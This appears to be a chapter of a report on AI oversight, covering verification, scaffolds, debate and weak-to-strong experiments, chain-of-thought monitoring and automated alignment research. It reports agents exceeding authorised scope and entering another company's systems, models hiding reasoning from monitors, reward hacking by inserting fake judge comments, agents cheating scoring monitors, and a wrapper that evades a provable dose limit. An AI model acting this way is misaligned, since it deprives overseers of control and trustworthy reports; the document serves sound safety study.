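
The rows with no loss are for networks that people verified without changing them, but with this approach people may never find a proof. Training a network to be verifiable makes proofs more likely but lowers accuracy. Judging by the transformers, this loss grows quickly as the task gets harder. None of the figures comes from a system remotely as capable as a current language model, so we can't tell from them how much ability a verifiable one would lose.

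### From stable labels to honest answers

Some of the competition's questions are close to what safety engineers need. One set concerns small networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, that help determine whether a controlled machine is safe. For every state in a given range, a tool has to prove that a machine in a safe state now will be in a safe state later. But each state consists of only two to six numbers, and someone has to specify which states are safe.

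The example closest to honesty is a network in Ladner and colleagues' report, with about 4,000 parameters, that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. European law requires a truthful answer to this question. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. They then generate many rephrasings of a sentence and find the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The verification tool tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the correct label.

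Even a successful proof would leave large gaps. A real user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers. A chatbot that recognises the question could also still answer it with a lie.

To prove that a system never deceives anyone, engineers would first need to define deception. Suppose an assistant wrongly says that 6 ml an hour is safe for a patient. It may have made a mistake, or worked out the right dose and hidden it. The output is the same in both cases, so a property defined only by inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that honesty has no workable definition when researchers can't tell what a model assesses to be true.

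Interpretability could help with this. If researchers found an internal signal that reliably showed when a model took a statement to be false, engineers could try to prove that the model never asserts a statement while the signal is on. The proof would rule out lying only if the signal meant what the researchers thought it meant for every statement the model might make.

Sensitivity bounds capture safe behavior even less well. "Give the drug" and "do not give the drug" are nearly the same text, but they should lead to opposite actions. A safe assistant has to be very sensitive to some small changes and ignore others, and a single number can't specify which.

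### What a scaffold can undo

A restriction on a model may not apply to the system that someone builds around it. Suppose a model only predicts text and has no memory or aims. A programmer can turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. Write a goal at the top of a text file, such as "get the hospital's pump software working".
2. Ask the model what a competent engineer would type next.
3. Run that command on a computer.
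4. Add the result to the file and return to step 2.

The model still only predicts. The file supplies the memory, the first line supplies the goal, and step 3 supplies the ability to act. The combined system works towards the goal as long as the loop runs.

Scaffolds can also restore ability that a restriction has taken away. A weak model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If the scaffold tests each step, catches 90% of the errors and retries those steps, the success rate rises to about 90%. A developer who measured the model alone would underestimate what the system could do.

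Proofs about a model may not carry over to the scaffold that runs it. If a scaffold runs a model six times in a row, using each output as the next input, a sensitivity bound of 10 for the model becomes 10^6 for the whole system. If the scaffold also picks the most likely token at each step, there is no bound, because a tiny change in two nearly equal probabilities can switch which token is picked and change the rest of the text.

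Someone can also get around a restriction on purpose. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper that translates a forbidden request into one the model accepts, has the model answer it, and translates the answer back. If a dosing model provably never recommends more than 10 ml an hour, a wrapper could ask it for half the desired dose and double the answer. To get 16 ml an hour, the wrapper would have the model recommend 8 ml, and the pump would deliver 16 even though the proof about the model was still correct.

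If developers release a model's weights, users can change the model. *The Singapore Consensus* reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data often undo the best current defences against tampering. A restriction added by training is therefore much easier to remove than one that comes from designing the system without the parts a given ability requires.

A restriction is safest at the point where the system affects the world. If the pump itself cannot deliver more than 10 ml an hour, neither the doubling trick nor retraining can raise the dose above that limit, provided the software can't alter the pump. This works for a pump because it has only one dangerous output and people can measure it, but it would be harder for an agent with internet access, which has a great many dangerous outputs.

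### Tools and agents

People have disagreed since at least 2012 about whether users would be content with systems that only advise. That May, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He argued that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A much more capable system could work the same way, finding the best action and explaining it to people instead of carrying it out.

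Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied the following month that a route planner is easy to use safely because people know what makes a good route and can state it simply. A plan for curing a disease could have millions of consequences, far too many to display. The system would need a model of what people care about to choose which ones to mention, and building that model is much of the problem the tool was supposed to avoid.

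Yudkowsky's objection is strong for broad plans but weak for narrow ones. For example, an engineer can state everything that matters about the battery schedule for a power line, so a tool that proposes such a schedule doesn't need to know anything else about human values.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would replace tools for economic reasons, even if tools were safe. He pointed out that a tool has to wait for a person to approve each action. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, each day's reviews take 83 hours. He also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, and it can learn to make those choices better, whereas a tool has to rely on people for all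 of this.

Events have largely supported the first argument, since AI agents already act faster than the people responsible for them can follow. The second argument is a problem for every restriction that keeps a model from acting. If choosing actions is a source of ability, making a model passive could reduce its ability much more than any accuracy figure shows.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took a different view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that most of what people want from advanced AI consists of bounded services, each doing a particular task with limited resources and time. One service might design a pump, another look for faults in the design and a third write the manual. AI systems could also automate the development of new services, so the collection could become as capable as any single agent without anyone building an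 agent with broad, long-term goals.

This answers part of Gwern's argument, because a bounded service can take actions and learn from them. A service that fixes a software bug can run thousands of tests without asking anyone, as long as it stops when the bug is gone or its budget runs out. People review the result instead of each action. Many of today's coding agents work roughly like this, so the spread of agents is also some evidence for Drexler's view.

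Bounded parts don't guarantee a bounded whole. A scaffold that calls one service after another towards an open-ended goal is an agent, even if each service is bounded, and users who find the pauses between services inconvenient will want to remove them. The pauses matter less than they might seem to, though. A pump has to respond within seconds, but its controller can be simple enough to verify. Designing a new pump takes broad knowledge, but it can wait a day for review. Drexler's reply is least convincing for tasks that require both speed and broad knowledge, such as defending a computer network against an automated attack.

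## How well supervisors work as the gap in ability grows

Defending a computer network against an automated attack may require an AI system too broad and too fast for anyone to verify. Its developers would then have to rely on a supervisor that may be much less capable than the system. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on this kind of supervision, often using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. Supervision often improves the results, but the gains are uneven and come mainly from tasks where the researchers already knew the right answers.

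### Four games between overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated supervision as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

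1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins about 9% of games.

Each AI model in the study had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how fast skill at a game rises with general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

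| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Choose between two answers that Houdinis defend | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, with another model narrating events | 9.4% |

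At this gap, the estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but a player who acted at random in those would almost never win.

The slopes of the lines are more encouraging for debate. Judges became more accurate as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, the Houdinis' ratings rose faster than the Guards' because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better.

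The estimates depend heavily on the games. The models acted deceptively only because they were instructed to, and a model that can describe an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out. Engels and colleagues also note that the hidden flaws in their study were often obvious to people. The estimates are better evidence for the trend, that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, than for how often oversight would fail in a real laboratory.

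### Why a chain of overseers helps and then hurts

Developers could cross a large gap in ability in small steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each one independently succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of five succeeds 0.9^5 = 59% of the time.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The developers want to oversee a system 800 points above their first Guard. The formula used by Engels and colleagues gives these results:

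| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best in this example. No check can succeed more than 91% of the time, however small the steps, because that is the Guard's chance against an equal. So past a certain point, an extra check adds more risk than it removes. If the Guard had no advantage over an equal, the best chain would have one step.

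The calculation multiplies the chances as if the steps were independent. They may not be, since a model that slips past one check could become the overseer at the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence could make the errors accumulate, or possibly reduce them.

### Strong students with weak teachers

OpenAI's Superalignment team tested weak-to-strong training in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how far a strong student got from its weak teacher's score towards its own ceiling:

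(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

With a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when training encouraged confident predictions, which made it easier for the student to disagree with its teacher. But no method worked consistently across settings. Results were particularly poor when the student had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. That task matters a great deal here because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

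Burns and colleagues warned that their experiment might be easier than supervising a superhuman system. GPT-4 had already read a great deal of text by people who could do the experiment's tasks well, but a superhuman system would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It might also be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make it easier for the system to copy its supervisors' mistakes.

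Later work found that the method is fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used data that differed from what the teachers had trained on. Ordinary training recovered only 11% of the gap for one pair of models and 30% for another, and one alternative method left the students worse than their teachers. A new method using three weak teachers recovered 75% and 86%. However, the gap was only about four percentage points of accuracy, much less than the difference between a person and a superhuman system might be. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the teacher is closer in size to the student, which is discouraging for supervising far more capable systems.

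### What debate adds when the judge can see everything

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong results for debate between language models. Two models argued over questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. AI judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without a debate and 76% after one. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

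A single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, helped judges less than two debaters did. With a single adviser, AI judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. Making the adviser more persuasive lowered the AI judges' accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it. This supports the idea that competition between debaters helps judges find the truth, at least when they can rely on genuine quotations.

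Quotations can help a judge who hasn't read the story a lot, but a person supervising a superhuman system might have all the evidence and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a wider range of nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

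The study also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real AI system would. The weak judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training a system on those verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. In debate, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason for the mixed results. One copy of a strong model answered a coding or logic problem, another copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The study compared this judge with one that heard only from the model that gave the answer.

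| Debaters | Judge | Change in the judge's score, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be chance. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was involved, reporting only that the critic disagreed. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but developers could measure both conditions before relying on a judge.

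Debate improved Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on logic problems even though Flash could solve only 12.5% of them alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. In theory, debate's main advantage comes from many rounds of argument, so these experiments hardly test it.

### People may be better judges than weak models

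Experiments with AI judges are cheaper, but the results may not apply to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. The human experiments had 507 participants, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

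Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. When several people's answers were combined by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing would be right half the time, and despite these gains, individuals who had read the debate were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change wasn't statistically significant, so the claim needs more evidence.

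Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. When similar AI judges discussed a debate, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A laboratory that replaced people with a panel of copies of one model could therefore lose correct verdicts that some of the copies had reached before the discussion.

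### Training a system to satisfy its judge

Most of these tests used existing models without further training. A system trained on a judge's verdicts has many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model to give answers to school mathematics problems that an AI judge would approve. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When the model was rewarded for correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's approval rate hardly changed. Judges from other model families also approved the misleading answers, so using several kinds of AI judge may not solve the problem.

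Debate can reduce this effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic to oppose it, the model soon learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed about the same for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

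The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct final answers directly. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap, or about two percentage points. The stability is more important than this small gain because, on tasks with no known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With a weakened judge, the critic also invented quotations. Letting the other side reply made that judge more reliable, so further rounds may help more when the judge is weak.

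In a separate experiment, the team rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned slowly, even though other training showed that it could tell right solutions from wrong ones. The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but in this experiment the critic could recognize a wrong solution much more easily than it could convince a weak judge that the solution was wrong.

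### Reading a system's written reasoning

A supervisor can also look at how a system reached its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. A person or another AI model can monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and researchers call it "monitorable" to the extent that this works. If a model wrote "I will report that the pump passed its tests, although I skipped them", a monitor might stop the model before anyone installed the software.

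In September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than earlier ones. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's safety report, which describes a "substantial decrease". Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from the same report on how often models could alter their reasoning when told to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

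Astra sometimes wrote less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all. Monitors could still look at its actions, but by then they might have less time to stop it.

OpenAI says the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told Astra to evade its monitors, so these results don't show that it usually hides what it is doing. The company found no sign that Astra concealed its reasoning inside unrelated text, and said it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment. That is good news if the flags are reliable, but if the monitor relied on the written reasoning to raise them, there could be fewer flags partly because the reasoning revealed less.

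The trend may continue. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which repeat some of their internal processing, would encourage other companies to go further and build models with completely unreadable reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading this kind of monitoring than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

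### Agents that exceeded their authority

Supervision also failed outside simulations in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing exceeded their authorised scope and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports similar incidents at Anthropic.

Supervision failed to keep the agents within their limits, even at companies with far more expertise in AI than most of their customers. It still helped explain the intrusion afterwards, though it couldn't undo it. In Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who led an outside investigation of the July incident, says the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI has since told two members of Congress that it is developing automatic ways to shut its models down,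 according to Bensinger.

The incidents alone don't give a failure rate, because calculating one also requires knowing in how many comparable runs agents stayed within their limits. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a failure rate in simulations with no access to real systems. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Financial Express reports. Astra often mentioned the task's limits in its reasoning before exceeding them, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had evidence to detect. Stating the limits more explicitly made this behaviour much less common.

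The institute's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra breaks restrictions less often. Both could be right, because one test covered ordinary coding work and the other gave the model an opportunity to attack. Judging a supervisor on the second kind of test is more cautious, because a mistake there would do the most harm.

### What laboratories use in practice

The debate experiments have had little visible effect on how companies supervise their products. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented use of such protocols in production at a frontier laboratory as of October 2026. Google DeepMind's debate-training study comes closest, but it was a research experiment. OpenAI says it heightened its monitoring for the GPT-6.2 models, but monitoring a model for misbehaviour is different from training it on the outcome of debates. Companies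 keep many of their training methods secret, so one of them may be using such a protocol.

The amount of work to supervise is growing quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. It also finds that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while people write fewer review comments per line.

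### From error rates to guarantees

Engels and colleagues cite an American aircraft standard of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. A hospital would need to test a supervisor on about 300,000 faulty pump programs, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100,000.

Researchers would also need to know which programs were faulty. They can score a judge on school mathematics because they have the answers. For work that no person can check, they would have to plant known faults or test the supervisor on easier work, and it might do worse on faults nobody thought to plant.

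Measured rates of misbehaviour can be misleading if a system recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), extra training cut o3's rate of withholding or distorting information from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that part of the drop might be due to models noticing the test. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

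The protocol in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has a formal guarantee, but the debate experiments give only an error rate for particular models on particular tasks. If the hospital replaces the model that writes its pump software with a more capable one, it has to measure its supervisor's error rate again.

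## What the trade-off means for superalignment research

Developers can use different methods to make different parts of an AI system's work safe. A hospital could require a formal proof for the code that limits an infusion pump's dose, rely on a forecast of harm for each treatment plan, and leave the medical research behind both to human judgement. Restriction can replace supervision only to the extent that people can specify a task in advance and check the result.

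### Three kinds of work

| Task | What people must specify | What they can check | What they still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem, or writing code to a full specification | The exact statement to prove | Every step of the proof | Whether the statement matches what they want |
| Forecasting harm | The harmful event, who is at risk and over what period | Past forecasts against what happened | Forecasts of rare harms, and of harm from actions that never took place |
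| Open-ended research | Only a broad aim | Code, calculations and repeated experiments | Which questions matter, and what the results imply together |

Writing a full specification takes care even for simple code. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts patients by age and requires only that each patient in the output is at least as old as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, so she also has to require that the output contains exactly the same patients as the input. A proof checker can then confirm that the program sorts every possible list correctly, and nobody has to judge the system that wrote it. For work like this, a rule that only proven code may run can replace supervision. Someone still has to read the specification, though, and this one doesn't limit how long the program can take.

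Forecasts of harm are harder to check, because only events can show whether they were right. If a guardrail puts the chance of harm at 1% for each of 1,000 treatment plans, and about ten of the plans do harm, its forecasts were accurate on average. With rare harms, this comparison reveals very little. A common way to score a forecast is the squared error,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a patient. A forecaster who gives exactly that figure scores 0.00009999 on average, and one who always answers "no chance" scores 0.0001. Training on this score would hardly favour the forecaster that knows about the danger. A logarithmic score punishes false certainty much more heavily, but only after a patient has died.

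People also don't find out whether a plan the guardrail blocked would have done harm. Developers can restrict how they train the forecaster, as LawZero proposes for its Predictor, but they still have to judge its forecasts when there is no record to compare them with.

Research involves the most judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, although they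 had no good evidence for it.

Physicists eventually corrected that mistake through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. This is too pessimistic for today's models, since their misbehaviour is often easy to spot and developers can correct it. The argument gets stronger as systems become able to do serious damage before anyone notices the error.

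Most research projects also contain crisp tasks. If a team tests whether a model lies, a proof can show that the code calculates the results correctly, but not that the test measures lying.

### A guardrail as capable as the agent

A guardrail can be far less smart than the agent it watches when the agent's work comes with a formal proof, because a 300-line program can check the proof. Bengio's claim that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent is much closer to the truth for forecasts of harm. Suppose an agent writes software for a drug pump, with a flaw that matters only when a nurse gives two particular drugs together. A guardrail that doesn't know how the drugs interact can't foresee the harm.

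A weaker guardrail might recognise that it doesn't understand the software, estimate a 10% chance of harm and block the software. That would be safe, but the hospital couldn't use any software too complicated for the guardrail to understand. In practice, a cautious but weak supervisor restricts the agent to work that the supervisor understands.

Caution also isn't enough if the agent looks for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000. An agent that tries harmful actions at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 1,000 attempts. Developers can reduce this to 0.1% by shutting the agent down the first time the guardrail blocks it. But an agent that can predict the guardrail's mistakes needs only one attempt, so the low average error rate and the shutdown rule give little protection against it.

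Bengio's condition is therefore very hard for a predictor without goals to meet. The predictor has to know as much as the agent about every field the agent works in, and forecast the results of a plan before the agent carries it out. It also has to learn to do this without being rewarded, as agents are, for the results of its actions. It could learn from records of what agents have done, but those records can't exist before the agents do, so a predictor might always lag behind the newest agents.

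This brings back part of the original problem, because people would again have to trust a system whose work they can't check. They would be trusting it with less, since the predictor only has to estimate the probability of harm, whereas an agent can write anything. The predictor's training also wouldn't reward it for misleading anyone. But LawZero's argument that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to arise by accident hasn't been tested. If a predictor is good enough to guard a powerful agent, someone could also steal it and run it in a loop as a powerful agent.

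Developers could make the predictor's task easier by having it forecast only harms that are visible soon after the action. Forecasting whether a command will send patient records outside the hospital takes far less knowledge than forecasting whether a new treatment will shorten lives. An agent might disguise the command, but a simple block on outgoing connections could still stop it. A limited supervisor is more useful for harms like these than for the slow or unfamiliar ones that people also find hardest to foresee.

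### AI systems as alignment researchers

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, and by 2026 Anthropic was testing parts of the idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) applied language models to scalable oversight. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models.

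They chose ten kinds of failure:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in documents or data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- answering confidently without knowing the answer

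For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same steps:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results the other agents had posted.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. A monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
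5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result.

The score on each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 53%. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

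For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. These checks matter because an agent can train a model to pass one test without making it safer. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

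### Twenty-eight people against 150 attempts

The study also collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

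The comparison is unfair to the people, who had one attempt each and couldn't use the results to revise their ideas. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck also inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would typically be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

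Part of the appeal of automation is also that agents can make more attempts than people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips, while paying a person to spend eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best version, found after 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, needed only about 2,400 training examples. It scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is close to OpenAI's original plan of using each model to align a stronger one, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the early version had already received some safety training. The score also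 covers only the ten known failures.

The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. The version on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which claims more than the evidence supports.

### Who checks the research?

The monitor caught the agent cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In others, it copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure.

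The true rate of cheating may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the main reviewer. It approved the code before training and later decided whether flagged attempts counted as cheating. A weakness in the model could therefore have both caused a mistake and hidden it. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

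Even without any cheating, somebody has to decide what the results mean for the safety of a new system. Suppose AI researchers write ten papers, each reporting evidence that would be twice as likely if the next model were honest as if it were secretly pursuing its own goals. A laboratory that started at even odds and treated the papers as independent would calculate odds of

2^10 = 1,024 to 1

in favour of honesty. But if all ten relied on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they might together be worth no more than one. The odds would then be 2 to 1, leaving a one in three chance that the model was dangerous. Every paper could be accurate, and the laboratory could still reach a disastrous conclusion.

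Bowkis and colleagues think that AI researchers would make this problem worse than it is among people. Copies of one model share their training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that people notice. Some mistakes may be too strange for a reviewer to look for. For example, an agent building a test for a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it was being tested.

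Debate and similar methods could break a large judgement into smaller ones, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions can't properly recombine uncertain judgements that depend on each other. This admission is significant because their co-author Geoffrey Irving co-invented debate.

Researchers can still measure how often reviewers fail. They could have AI systems repeat research that people finished after the systems' training data ended, and compare the conclusions. They could also ask non-experts to review work with AI help and have experts grade their verdicts, or insert errors into papers and count how many the reviewers find. These tests would measure error rates on questions whose answers somebody already knows, and reviewers might do worse on new ones. Still, a laboratory would be reckless to rely on reviewers without at least this evidence.

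People currently have to check the work with AI help, and they have no formal test of whether they are checking it well. Restricting the AI systems doing the research to crisp tasks would make their output easier to trust, but people would then have to do all the fuzzy work themselves. That may be too slow if other AI systems are speeding up the research that makes models more capable.

### When competitors don't accept the same limits

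A laboratory that built only verifiable systems would probably lose customers to competitors with more capable ones. Even a temporary pause is difficult to promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

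A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take over. But if every company followed the same rule, only a clear leader would ever pause, so in a close race nobody would.

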